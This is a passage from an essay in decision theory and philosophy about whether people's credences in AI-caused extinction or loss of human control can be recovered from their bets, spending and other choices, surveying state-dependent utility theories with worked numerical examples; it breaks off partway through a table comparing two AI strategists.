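Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-dependent utilities*, prove a related theorem in which people compare lotteries in different states and no prize has to have the same value in every state. An earlier theory by Peter Fishburn also let people compare acts across different events, but it assumed that, for any two mutually exclusive events, the consequences available in one could not all be better than those available in the other. Karni and Schmeidler reject this assumption because it fails for life insurance, where someone may prefer every outcome in which they live to every outcome in which they die. It would also fail for human extinction, for the same reason.

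### Choices that nobody could face

Some hypothetical rankings are close to ordinary choices. Karni and Schmeidler describe a football fan deciding whether to watch a game in the stadium or at home. Before hearing the weather forecast, the fan can say they will stay home unless the chance of rain is below 10%. This only requires the fan to imagine having different beliefs.

But the method also needs comparisons between lotteries that give the states different probabilities. The person in the example had to compare "$100,000 and humans have lost control" with a lottery in which humans would probably lose control but might not. A chooser has one set of beliefs at a time, so nobody could face this choice, even in imagination. Baccelli calls such comparisons impossible choices. They still improve on the impossible acts that Savage's fuller descriptions required, because each option makes sense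 on its own.

Karni and Schmeidler reply that people reveal such preferences whenever they change the odds. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land is choosing one set of probabilities of survival over another. Karni and Schmeidler admit that for some pairs of lotteries it is hard to imagine an experiment that would reveal the preference.

Researchers could ask people these questions about AI in a survey now, and most people would probably understand them. But nobody could deliver the lotteries, so researchers would have to take people's word, as they do when they ask for a credence directly. The method still has the advantage that its answer depends partly on real bets. If someone says their credence in loss of control is 0.2 but the division gives 0.02, at least one of their answers must be wrong, and a direct question alone would not have exposed the error.

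The result is also sensitive to judgements that people may find hard to make. If the person in the example had equated "$100,000 and humans have lost control" with a 2% chance of the best pair instead of 4%, the same bets would have implied a credence of one third instead of one fifth. Few people have thought carefully enough about how useful money would be to them under AI rule to choose between 2% and 4%.

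### Why extinction still resists

For someone who would not care about any payment after extinction, the method requires dividing zero by zero, because a prize paid after extinction adds no value in either the hypothetical ranking or the ordinary one. The hypothetical ranking can show that extinction is conatively null and how terrible the person thinks it would be. But knowing how terrible they think it would be doesn't help to find their credence in extinction, because ordinary bets depend only on what prizes add. Karni and Schmeidler accept that the probability of such a state can be any number from zero up to but not including one. Their method then determines only the relative probabilities of the other states.

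It does make progress with people who care about something after extinction. One example was the person who would pay to seal nuclear waste for the sake of any animals that outlived us. Suppose that their hypothetical ranking shows that sealing the waste would add 2 units of utility if humans were extinct, and that $1,000 adds 1 unit if humans survive. If they would pay at most $100, and would miss the money only if humans survive, then

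c × 2 = (1 − c) × 0.1, so c is about 0.05

So a well-chosen prize can measure even a credence in extinction, provided that the person has firm preferences about a world without people.

### One stipulated probability is not enough

Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a less demanding system in 1983. It avoids the impossible choices by asking people to rank acts under one stipulated set of probabilities for the states. For example, a researcher might ask which tickets a person would prefer if there were a 50% chance that humans will lose control.

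*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) shows that this system doesn't guarantee a unique credence, because the result depends on which probability the researcher stipulates. Suppose that under the 50% stipulation the person values a ticket on loss of control 0.4 times as much as a ticket on the alternative. The researcher infers that money is worth 0.4 times as much to the person after loss of control as it is otherwise. Combined with the bets described above, this gives a credence of 0.2.

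Another researcher stipulates a 90% chance of loss of control. If money is worth 0.4 times as much after loss of control, the person should now value the ticket on loss of control 3.6 times as much as the other ticket (0.9 × 0.4 / 0.1). If they value it only 1.8 times as much, this researcher will infer that money is worth 0.2 times as much and that the person's credence in loss of control is one third. The 1983 system allows this mismatch because it links a hypothetical ranking to ordinary bets but not to other hypothetical rankings. The 1980 theory rules it out by requiring a single ranking that covers every stipulation and includes the impossible choices.

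Karni and Mongin also consider people whose bets satisfy the usual requirement of state-independence, as the bets in the example do. For these people, the 1980 method may give a different credence from the standard one, just as 0.2 differs from 0.09. Karni and Mongin argue that the credence from the 1980 method is the one that appropriately represents the person's beliefs.

### How influence over events can reveal beliefs

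People choose between different probabilities in real life when they can influence what happens. In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze saw that such influence (moral hazard) could help to separate beliefs from values. Decision theorists usually treat it as a nuisance. In an example from Drèze, an archer who would win $100 by missing a target may miss it on purpose, so the archer's bets are a poor guide to how accurately the archer expects to shoot.

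Ordinary bets change only the prizes within each state, so they can't be used to measure how much better one state is than another. The value of an act that shifts probability from one state to another does depend on that difference. The two officials described earlier both had an expected loss of 30 from an AI catastrophe, but a measure that lowered its probability by 0.1 was worth 10 to one and 5 to the other. Dividing these values by 0.1 gives their losses from a catastrophe, 100 and 50, and dividing 30 by those losses gives their credences, 0.3 and 0.6.

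In Drèze's theory, a person can bring about any of a set of probabilities, and for each act they bring about the ones that suit it best. An observer doesn't need to see how they do this. The influence shows up in choices about timing. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an archer gets paid for hitting the target or for missing it. Someone with no influence over the shot doesn't mind whether the toss comes before or after it, but the archer wants to see the coin first and aim accordingly. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze justifies the theory by weakening a standard axiom that implies the timing makes no difference.

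Baccelli gives a simple version of the result. Suppose an observer wants to replace the person's probabilities with others that fit the same choices. As before, the observer multiplies the probability of each state by some number m and divides the utilities there by the same number. If acts do not affect probabilities, almost any set of multipliers will work. If they do, the same multipliers have to work for every act, and the new probabilities must always sum to one:

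m(s₁)·p(s₁ given *f*) + … + m(sₙ)·p(sₙ given *f*) = 1, for every act *f*

Each act that shifts the probabilities in a new way adds another equation. If there are as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every multiplier must equal 1, so no other probabilities fit the person's choices.

Baccelli illustrates the condition with three states. The left-hand column below shows the probabilities that three acts would bring about, and the right-hand column shows alternatives that fit the same choices:

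| Act | Actual probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 | Alternative probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| B | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| C | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

The multipliers are 2, 1 and 2/3 in every row. They work because state 3 is three times as likely as state 1 whatever the person does. If act B instead leads to probabilities of 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4, and act C to 3/10, 1/10 and 3/5, the three sets of probabilities are linearly independent and no alternative exists.

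Suppose state 1 is human extinction, state 2 is continued human control and state 3 is disempowerment. Act C then halves both dangers compared with act A. If every safety measure cut the two dangers in the same proportion, an observer could not infer from a person's choices among these measures how likely that person thought extinction was compared with disempowerment. The observer would also need to see choices about measures that affect the two dangers differently, such as shelters that might prevent extinction but would not keep humans in control.

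The result depends on assumptions that suit AI less well. Baccelli assumes that exerting influence is equally burdensome however the person uses it, whereas safety measures vary greatly in cost and effort. Every state must also have a positive probability under every act, and utility may depend on the state but not also on the act. Without this last restriction, an observer could choose new multipliers for each act and the original problem would return. Baccelli thinks that utility that also depends on the act has no clear interpretation, but a laboratory might well think it worse to lose control of AI after racing ahead than after years of caution. More generally, Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that influence over events is not enough by itself to identify beliefs.

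### What spending on AI safety reveals

People do spend money to make an AI catastrophe less likely, so one might hope to learn their credences from what they spend. Suppose someone has a credence of p in extinction and thinks that a programme would lower it by d. Let G be what survival is worth to them in dollars, and assume that each dollar is worth the same to them if they survive. They will miss the money only if they survive, which has a probability of 1 − p + d if the programme goes ahead. The most they would pay for it is therefore

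payment = d × G / (1 − p + d)

Several people could pay about the same amount for different reasons:

| Credence in extinction | Believed reduction in the risk | Worth of survival | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | $10 million | $11,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | $10 million | $20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | $18 million | $20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | $10 million | $20,000 |

The others would all pay the same amount, more than the person in the top row, because they think extinction more likely, value survival more, or have more faith in the programme. When the credence in extinction is low, changing it has the least effect on the payment. Raising it from 1% to 10% adds only about a tenth, whereas doubling G or d roughly doubles the payment. So a large donation to AI safety mainly suggests that the donor thinks a lot is at stake and that the work will help. Someone who gives nothing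 may be just as worried about extinction but think the research is useless.

The officials' credences were easier to find because an observer could also see what insurance they would buy, and because both agreed about how much the measure would help. Nobody can usefully insure against extinction, but an observer could compare what a person would pay for reductions in risk of different sizes. By the formula, removing 20 percentage points of risk is worth 1.8 times as much as removing 10 to someone with a credence of 0.2 in extinction, and 1.7 times as much to someone with a credence of 0.5. However, paying for such large reductions would use up much of a person's wealth, making each further dollar harder to give up. This would also make the payment for the larger reduction less than twice the payment for the smaller one, and could easily hide the difference between 1.8 and 1.7.

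Still, safety spending provides some evidence that bets can't provide. If someone wouldn't care about payments after extinction but spends money to prevent it, they must think it could happen and would be bad.

### When influence is not necessary

Drèze believed that the probability of an event "can be defined precisely only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Drèze and Rustichini maintain this view in a survey, and suggest using hypothetical preferences when people cannot influence the event. In his reappraisal of the problem, Baccelli argues that people who depart from expected utility can reveal their beliefs without influencing anything.

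The same equations apply to someone who follows the maxmin rule described earlier and so judges each act by its worst case. Different acts are at their worst under different probabilities, so the probabilities that matter vary from act to act, just as they do when people can influence events. If enough of these sets of probabilities are linearly independent, no other combination of probabilities and utilities fits the person's choices. Conversely, someone who can bring about the most favourable probabilities makes the same choices as an optimist who has no influence but always assumes the best. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices in Drèze's theory whether a person has influence.

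Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* extends this to a much wider range of decision rules and calls expected utility a "knife-edge case" in which identification fails. The main requirement is that the person be uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to them. In the simplest example, someone buying health insurance considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 and judges each option by the worst of them. They buy cover until they would be equally well off with or without an injury, so the amount they buy shows which payments make the two states equally good.

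The same reasoning could apply to insurance against losing one's job to AI. Suppose a very cautious person with $100,000 pays $6,000 for a policy that would pay them $66,000 if AI took their job. They would end up with $94,000 if they kept the job and $160,000 if they lost it. If this is exactly the cover they want, the two outcomes must be equally good to them, so an observer can use this pair of outcomes in place of a constant prize.

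There may be no payment large enough to make someone as well off after a catastrophe as they would be without it. Suppose someone considers probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4 for loss of human control, and would be worse off after it than without it, however much money they had in either case. The worst case for every act is then a probability of 0.4, so they choose like someone who maximises expected utility with a credence of 0.4, and the original problem returns. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* faces a similar obstacle. It combines bets, actions that influence events, and signals about those events, and it uses bets whose payments leave the person equally well off whatever happens. Such bets may not exist if one of the outcomes is a catastrophe.

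Baccelli regards the new results as limited good news. They don't help recover the beliefs of people who maximise expected utility, which many decision theorists consider the rational rule. For everyone else, whether choices reveal beliefs depends on what those beliefs are. It is also unclear whether the sets of probabilities describe only beliefs. Someone who acts on a 40% chance of disaster may find that figure plausible, or may just be cautious when they don't know the odds.

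### Repeated choices under changing information

The economist Jay Lu uses information instead of influence to recover beliefs. His *Bayesian Identification* (2019) assumes that people update their beliefs correctly. It also assumes that new information changes their beliefs but not their tastes, as UCI Social Sciences' *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016) explains. The observer doesn't see the information a person receives on each occasion, so the person's choices look random, but how often the person makes each choice reveals something about both beliefs and tastes.

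UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* gives the example of a manager who hires few applicants from a minority group. The manager may think that few of them are qualified, or may dislike working with them. Suppose that each applicant takes a test that 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants pass, and that the manager hires exactly those who pass, which turns out to be 38% of the group. If this is also the pass rate that the manager expects, and q is the manager's credence that an applicant is qualified before seeing the result, then

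0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.38, so q = 0.3

By the rules of probability, the manager's credence that an applicant who passed is qualified is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The observer can vary the wage and see at what wage the manager stops hiring such applicants. If the manager turns them away when a credence of 0.63 would make hiring them profitable, the reason must be distaste rather than doubt about their abilities.

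This calculation assumes that the observer knows how the test's results depend on the state. Lu proves that choice frequencies under a single source of information are then enough to recover beliefs. Without that knowledge, the observer needs choices made under two sources, one strictly more informative than the other. The manager's decisions before and after the company introduces a test could provide such choices. UCLA Economics suggests similar comparisons for lenders who adopt automated credit scoring, and for doctors who get better diagnostic tools but may have financial reasons to recommend a drug.

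Repetition is essential because Mrs Smith's single scan could not reveal a mistaken estimate of her husband's credence. The scan multiplied the true odds and the mistaken odds by the same factor. The frequencies of results over many scans would provide a further equation, because they show how likely the husband should have thought each result beforehand.

Some decisions about AI do recur. If a laboratory tests dozens of models before release, how often it delays them might reveal how likely it thinks a typical model is to have a serious flaw and how much it minds releasing a flawed one. The models would have to be similar enough for the decisions to count as repetitions, which is doubtful when each model is much more capable than the last.

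Extinction or a permanent loss of human control can happen only once, and the evidence about it arrives as a single sequence of events, so the observer has no frequencies to work with. Pooling many people's choices would not solve this, because the observer would have to assume that they share the same initial beliefs and values, which is usually what the observer wants to find out. New information about AI might also change what people want. Someone who learned that AI systems could have rich inner lives might mind human extinction less, and the method would misread the change in their choices as a change in belief.

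### Asking about a proxy

A more recent method needs no repetition. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) suggests asking people about a related event in which they have no stake. In the main example, a man is paralysed and his wife values money much more if he recovers. Her willingness to buy insurance would imply a credence of 0.90 in his recovery if money were worth the same to her either way. The husband then unknowingly takes part in a drug trial, with an equal chance of receiving the drug or a placebo.

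Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. The researcher can therefore pay her for accurate answers about the treatment, with one payment due if he recovers and another if he does not. Within each case, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he took the drug or the placebo. She says that he is 80% likely to have received the drug if he recovers and 40% likely if he does not. These answers have to average out to the known 50%. If q is her credence in his recovery during the trial, then

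0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.25

Her probability that he receives the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. The placebo has a probability of 0.5, so her credence that he would recover on the placebo is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. A placebo should not change his chances, so 0.10 was also her credence before the trial, far below the 0.90 inferred from her insurance choices.

The method makes four assumptions:

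- The person has no stake in the proxy once the state is known.
- Some result of the proxy, such as the placebo, leaves their original credence unchanged.
- They accept the stated probabilities for the proxy.
- Their answers about the proxy differ enough from state to state to give a single solution.

Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. It is much more plausible that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took than that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

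Where no natural proxy exists, Tsakas suggests constructing one from forecasts. Suppose a researcher shows someone a forecast that humans will lose control of AI by 2050, and says there is a 50% chance that it came from an expert and that it is otherwise random noise. The person says that the forecast is 75% likely to be the expert's if humans do lose control, and 45% likely if they don't. The same calculation gives a credence of about 0.17 in loss of control. Hardly anyone would care where an old forecast had come from after such an event, so the most important assumption seems to hold.

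But small errors in the answers can change the result a lot. If the person had said 42% instead of 45%, the calculation would have given about 0.12, and if they had said 47%, about 0.05. People often make larger errors when reasoning about conditional probabilities, and Tsakas acknowledges that researchers would need to correct for such biases.

The researcher must also be able to pay in each state. After a loss of control, payment could still work even if money had lost most of its value, as long as it was worth something to the person and someone could make the payment. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay, so no reward could encourage an accurate answer about where the forecast would have come from. The researcher could ask the question without offering payment, but could just as easily ask for the credence itself.

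## Are credences about such outcomes well defined?

When nobody could collect a payment, the main evidence about a person's credence in extinction is what the person says. A sceptic may doubt that any definite credence lies behind the words. The sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A person's credence in an outcome is well defined only if their dispositions to choose fix it.
2. If an outcome changes what every prize is worth to them, their dispositions to choose do not fix their credence in it.
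3. Therefore, their credences in such outcomes are not well defined.

Two other complaints about the same numbers do not imply that a credence is undefined. One is that nobody could work out the credence from choices. Mr Smith's bets did not reveal how likely he thought his wife was to die, although he had a definite credence. The other is that the credence rests on too little evidence, which is what Shendruk meant by calling p(doom) a hunch. But someone who glances at a cloud and feels 70% sure of rain may have a definite credence based on hardly any evidence.

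A speaker might give a 20% probability to each of three outcomes: human extinction from AI, an AI successor world in which people live on under AI control, and drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. A dollar is worth the same to the speaker whether or not the ball is red, but in the successor world it might be worth more or less than now. The speaker also doesn't know how good that world would be, because nobody has shown whether such AI systems could feel anything.

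### Testing the premises

The first premise would make every credence undefined, including the one about the urn. An observer can multiply probabilities and divide utilities, as in the earlier proof, to give the speaker a credence of 0.1 in red and suppose that money is worth 2.25 times as much to the speaker after a red ball. This description would be consistent with every choice the speaker makes between bets. Nobody would believe it, because a red ball doesn't make money more useful, but that is a fact about the speaker's life rather than a further choice. A sceptic who accepts the 20% for the urn already relies on such facts, and needs a reason to ignore them for extinction.

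Much of the premise's appeal comes from representation theorems such as Savage's, which turn a person's preferences into probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) object in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. Similarly, a person can have the same preferences as an expected utility maximiser without having the same credences.

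Identifying the theorem's probabilities with real credences therefore requires a further assumption. If the assumption is a claim about psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If it is a definition, so that "degree of belief" means whatever number the theorem produces, it may have little to do with what we ordinarily call confidence. For example, the definition would assign zero credence in extinction to someone who is terrified of it but indifferent to any payment after it.

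The second premise is true of bets made by people who maximise expected utility. It is weaker for other choices, because people may reveal something about their credences when they pay to prevent an outcome or depart from expected utility. The premise is hardest to reject for extinction, where such choices usually show only that the credence is above zero.

The sceptic's argument also depends on what counts as a choice. A person chooses to answer "20%" when an interviewer asks for a probability. If the sceptic counts that as a choice, the second premise looks doubtful, because a steady disposition to give that answer sincerely picks out a number. If the sceptic excludes speech, the first premise needs a new defence. Economists often discount what people say because nothing is at stake in saying it. That is a good reason to check reports against conduct, but it concerns how well we can measure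 credences rather than whether they exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "choose" means the same in both, but "not well defined" can mean either that the speaker has no credence at all or that no single number is correct. Choices compatible with many probabilities support only the second, weaker claim. The argument also applies to values. Baccelli points out that the problems of identifying beliefs and utilities are inseparable, so a sceptic who dismisses the 20% cannot take for granted how much the speaker minds extinction.

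### Only betting rates exist

De Finetti began his treatise on probability with the statement "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that probabilities exist only in people's minds. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, goes further and argues that even people's minds contain no numerical measure of pure belief, free of any attitude towards money. On his view, the rate at which someone will bet does exist, and this is the risk-neutral probability described earlier. Nau and McCardle (1991) had already described personal probabilities and utilities as "inseparable and to some extent indeterminate". Nau can accept the sceptic's conclusion because he thinks betting rates are enough for statistics, decisions and economics.

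The best argument for this view is that people can learn from evidence using betting rates alone. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to the speaker in the successor world, and that a safety test has just produced a result that is three times as likely if that world is coming as if it isn't. Treat everything else as a single alternative in which a dollar keeps its usual worth:

| | Before the test | After the test |
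|---|---|---|
| Credence in the successor world | 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) | 0.43 (odds of 3 to 4) |
| Betting rate | 0.11 (odds of 1 to 8) | 0.27 (odds of 3 to 8) |

The evidence multiplies both sets of odds by three, so a statistician could calculate the new betting rate of 0.27 from the old rate of 0.11 without knowing the "true" credence.

Nau states that this requires the person to have no intrinsic interest in the experiment's result and no influence over it, whether the hypothesis is true or false. News about AI often fails this condition. Suppose the speaker learns that the AI systems most likely to take over would respect human property, and so expects a dollar to keep its full value in the successor world. Their betting rate would rise from 0.11 to 0.20, even if the news made a takeover no more likely.

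For extinction, the betting rate can't respond to evidence. If the speaker would not care about a payment after extinction, their betting odds on it are zero. Evidence multiplies the odds, and any multiple of zero is zero. The speaker's 20% is therefore false as a betting rate for extinction, though it is correct for the urn. Nau could reply that the speaker can still put a price on preventing extinction, and that this price is all they need to decide what to do. But that would not help someone like Mrs Smith, who wanted an expert's opinion of the risk, not a prediction of the expert's bets.

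Betting rates can also differ from credences even when money is worth the same in every outcome. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, discuss cases in which a person's credence in a proposition differs from their credence that it would be true if they bet on it. Suppose the head of an AI company gives a disaster a probability of 0.2 but expects that betting on it publicly would frighten governments into action and lower that to 0.1. The bet would then be worth taking only at odds based on 0.1.

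The speaker's betting rate on the successor world can depend on what they think of the successors. Suppose the speaker would spend any winnings there on the AI systems' welfare, so a dollar there is worth as much as it is now if the systems can feel and nothing if they can't. If the speaker thinks the two equally likely, they will pay 11 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that world comes about. If they become 90% confident that the systems can feel, they will pay 18 cents, even though they think AI control is no more likely than before.

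### Credence as a basic attitude

Other theorists start with confidence itself. The statistician Morris DeGroot took judgements of the form "this is at least as likely as that" as primitive, and measured them against an auxiliary experiment, such as a spinner equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial. If someone thinks extinction is exactly as likely as the spinner stopping in a particular fifth of the dial, their credence is 0.2, and nobody has to win or lose anything for it to be measured. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* calls such approaches epistemic because they explain the numbers through relations between beliefs, and contrasts them with approaches that rely on how beliefs and desires produce choices.

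In 2007 Lina Eriksson and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that degree of belief may not need a definition in simpler terms, much as a science can use a basic concept without defining it. One of their reasons is close to Joyce's point about the Buddhist who had extinguished all desire. Meacham and Weisberg also favour starting with the ordinary notion of confidence and refining it as psychology improves. They note that beliefs are connected with fear, anger, perception and memory as well as with choice. These connections are loose, since many people who know that cockroaches are harmless will leave a room to avoid one. But even if a person's credence in extinction has no effect on their bets, it can affect how frightened they are, which news surprises them and what they tell their children to expect.

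On this view, rules for good belief don't depend on money either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Those credences are faulty even if the person never bets. In 1998 Joyce proposed that the fault is inaccuracy, or distance from the truth. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there is an alternative set that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

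For example, suppose someone gives 0.20 to extinction and only 0.70 to survival. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalise each credence by its squared distance from that number:

| Credences in extinction and survival | Total penalty if humans go extinct | Total penalty if humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

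The second pair is closer to the truth in both cases. The penalty for inaccuracy applies even if everyone is dead, because nobody has to collect or pay it. But these rules don't settle whether the speaker's credence should be 0.20 or 0.02, since either is acceptable as long as the credence in survival brings the total to 1, so they don't answer the complaint that the number lacks evidence.

Measuring accuracy in this way also assumes something like a constant prize, because it treats an error of a given size as equally bad whether or not humans go extinct. If errors counted only half as much in a world without people, someone with a credence of 0.20 would minimise their expected penalty by reporting 0.11, the same number as in the betting example. The assumption is easier to defend here than for money, because a credence can be close to the truth even if nobody has a use for it.

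A more serious worry is that the theory leaves credence unconnected to action. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that Joyce's argument doesn't link credences to what people do, and that representation theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct are anyone's credences. Easwaran wants to start from a credence that has nothing to do with practical aims and derive rules for preference from it. Starting from credence seems right for extinction, because we want people's beliefs about it to guide their efforts to prevent it, even if we can't infer the beliefs from those efforts.

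If credence is a basic attitude, the speaker's 20% for extinction means the same as their 20% for the urn, and their report is true if they are equally confident of both. They may not be able to tell whether they are. The form of a question can change people's estimates of AI risk by several orders of magnitude, so introspection may not find a number that existed before the question was asked. The 20% for the successor world also has this meaning, because "AI systems hold control" is true or false regardless of how good that would be. But the accuracy of a credence in "a successor world worth having" can be calculated only if there is a truth about which worlds are worth having, and philosophers disagree about whether there is.

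### The best overall interpretation

A third group of philosophers would agree that choices alone don't determine a person's credences, but doubt that a credence could be independent of everything the person does, says and has seen. In 1974 David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis's answer was to look for the interpretation that does best overall at making sense of Karl's behaviour, fitting what he says, and giving him beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone with his history. On this approach, Karl's credences are whatever the best interpretation assigns.

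This explains why nobody takes seriously the claim that the speaker has a credence of 0.1 in drawing a red ball. That interpretation fits the bets, but it doesn't account for the speaker having just inspected the urn, contradicts what they say, and implies that they inexplicably value money more after a red ball is drawn.

An example from the debate over representation theorems shows why evidence beyond preferences is needed to identify credences. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes is struck on the head and acquires the credences and values of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and wants her endangered, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Someone who applied a representation theorem to his preferences would attribute his old beliefs to him. An interpreter who also listened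 to him might notice the change. If his speech and feelings had not changed either, Lewis would have little reason to say that Holmes had acquired new beliefs, but someone who thinks credence is a basic attitude could insist that he had.

Their other example shows that preferences don't even require credences to be probabilities. Take any credence p below 1 and replace it with

1/(1 − p) − 2

Suppose we move credences to a new scale, on which 0.2 becomes −0.75, 0.5 becomes 0 and certainty becomes infinity. The order of the propositions stays the same, so someone who always prefers to stake a prize on the more likely proposition will have the same preferences on either scale. The philosopher David Christensen had hoped to derive the rules of probability from a principle that people ought to prefer such bets. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many sets of numbers that break those rules also satisfy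 the principle. The principle also fails when utility depends on the state. Unless Christensen restricted it to prizes that are still worth having, it would require someone who thinks extinction more likely than survival to prefer a ticket that pays only after extinction.

Lyle Zynda treats the many possible scales as different notations for the same beliefs. On his view, only the order is real, so someone can think extinction more likely than a pandemic but not twice as likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then lose the difference between "more likely" and "much more likely", and can't say that one person is more confident than another. On Zynda's view, LeCun and Yampolskiy would not disagree about how likely doom is, which is hard to believe. DeGroot's dial would restore some of the comparison, because LeCun would think doom less likely than the spinner stopping in a given tenth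 of the dial, and Yampolskiy would think it more likely. But we would have to assume that they regard the dial in the same way.

An interpreter has plenty of information about a speaker's credence in extinction if the speaker has studied the subject, repeats the figure in different settings and has changed careers because of it. Those actions would make no sense if the credence were zero. But the requirement of reasonable belief narrows down the credence much less here than in the urn case, because informed people with similar evidence give very different estimates. On Lewis's approach, weak evidence about extinction can therefore make a credence less definite as well as less well supported. If nothing in the speaker's reasoning favours 20% over 15%, and they would have said 15% on another day, the best interpretation may not favour 20% either.

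The successor world adds a further difficulty because an interpreter has to decide both how likely the speaker thinks it is and how good they think it would be, with no agreed view of what a reasonable person should want for AI successors. Bets help a little, since people in that world could still collect on them, but they can't settle how the speaker would weigh a flourishing AI civilisation against the loss of human control.

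The main objection to this approach is that nobody has said exactly how to weigh the constraints. Suppose the speaker says the risk is 20%, has prepared as if it were 2%, and has read arguments that would lead most people to estimate 5%. One interpreter may trust what the speaker says and conclude that the speaker is weak-willed, while another may trust the speaker's preparations and conclude that the speaker exaggerates. If both interpretations are equally good, Lewis's approach yields no single credence.

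### A range of probability and utility pairs

When several interpretations fit equally well, we could keep all of them. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) gives a mathematical account of people who cannot compare some of their options. Such a person's preferences may fit a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. We can think of the set as a committee whose members have different beliefs and values. The person definitely prefers one option to another only if every member does. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had earlier given axioms for such sets.

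It matters that the probabilities and utilities come in pairs. Suppose one member of the committee gives extinction a probability of 0.1 and counts it as a loss of 100, while another gives it 0.3 and counts it as a loss of 20:

| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.1 | Expected loss of 10 (first member) | Expected loss of 2 |
| Probability of 0.3 | Expected loss of 30 | Expected loss of 6 (second member) |

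Paying 5 to remove the danger entirely is better than not paying under both members, so the person should pay, although their credence is indefinite. If we reported only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss between 20 and 100, the expected loss could be anything from 2 to 30, and we couldn't tell whether the person should pay. Averages would also be misleading, because the average probability of 0.2 and the average loss of 60 give an expected loss of 12, which is higher than under either member. At a price of 8, paying is better under one member and worse under the other, so the person's preferences don't settle what to do.

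Nau also defines lower and upper probabilities through choices. Suppose a ticket pays the best prize if an event occurs. If someone prefers this ticket to a 10% chance of the same prize, then the event's lower probability is at least 0.1. This again assumes that the best prize has the same value in every state, and that the worst prize does too, which Nau calls "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". Someone who would not care about the prize after extinction would prefer even a tiny chance of winning it now to a ticket that pays only if extinction occurs. The lower and upper probabilities of extinction would then both be zero, which is falsely precise.

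The set therefore has to include utilities that depend on the state, and its size depends on what else we know about the speaker. In the urn case, a dollar is worth the same whatever is drawn, so the speaker's willingness to pay 20 cents for a ticket implies a credence of 0.20. Suppose they would pay 11 cents for a ticket on the successor world, and everything else we know about them suggests that a dollar there would be worth between 0.2 and 0.8 times as much as it is otherwise. Their credence then lies between about 14% and 38%. For extinction, bets alone put almost no limit on the credence, though a ranking of news of the kind Jeffrey used might narrow the range considerably.

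One objection is that the ends of such a range are no better grounded than a single number. The 14% and 38% come from the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, and nobody could justify choosing those over 0.75 and 0.25. Another objection is that the range may describe only the observer's ignorance. If credence is a basic attitude and the speaker is exactly as confident in extinction as in drawing a red ball, their credence is 0.20, even if other numbers also fit their bets.

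The speaker can help answer that second objection. We can ask them whether extinction is more likely than the spinner stopping in a sector that covers 5% of the dial, then 10%, and so on. They may say yes without hesitation up to 10% and no from 35% upwards, but be unable to decide in between even after careful thought. Their credence then seems better described as somewhat indefinite than as an exact value they can't find. "I give 20%" would still be a fair summary of their opinion, but "I give 2%" would misreport it. The questions involve no prizes, so this indefiniteness doesn't come from the worth of money after extinction, and the speaker might hesitate in the same way over an ordinary election.

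## What this means for disputes over AI strategy

People who argue about whether to slow AI down often want to know whether they disagree about what will happen or about what matters. They may not be able to tell from the policies they favour, because people can support the same policy while disagreeing about both.

### Two strategists who always agree

Strategist A has the credences and utilities of the laboratory in the earlier example, including a credence of 0.3 that alignment is hard. Strategist B has a credence of only 0.1. But B gives everything that happens if alignment is hard three times the weight that A does, and everything that happens if it is easy 7/9 of the weight. Nobody can change how hard alignment is. The lower rows of the table show what happens after both learn of a failed safety test, which they agree is three times as likely if alignment is hard:

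| | Credence in "hard" | Score for delay | Score for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the test | 0.30 | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
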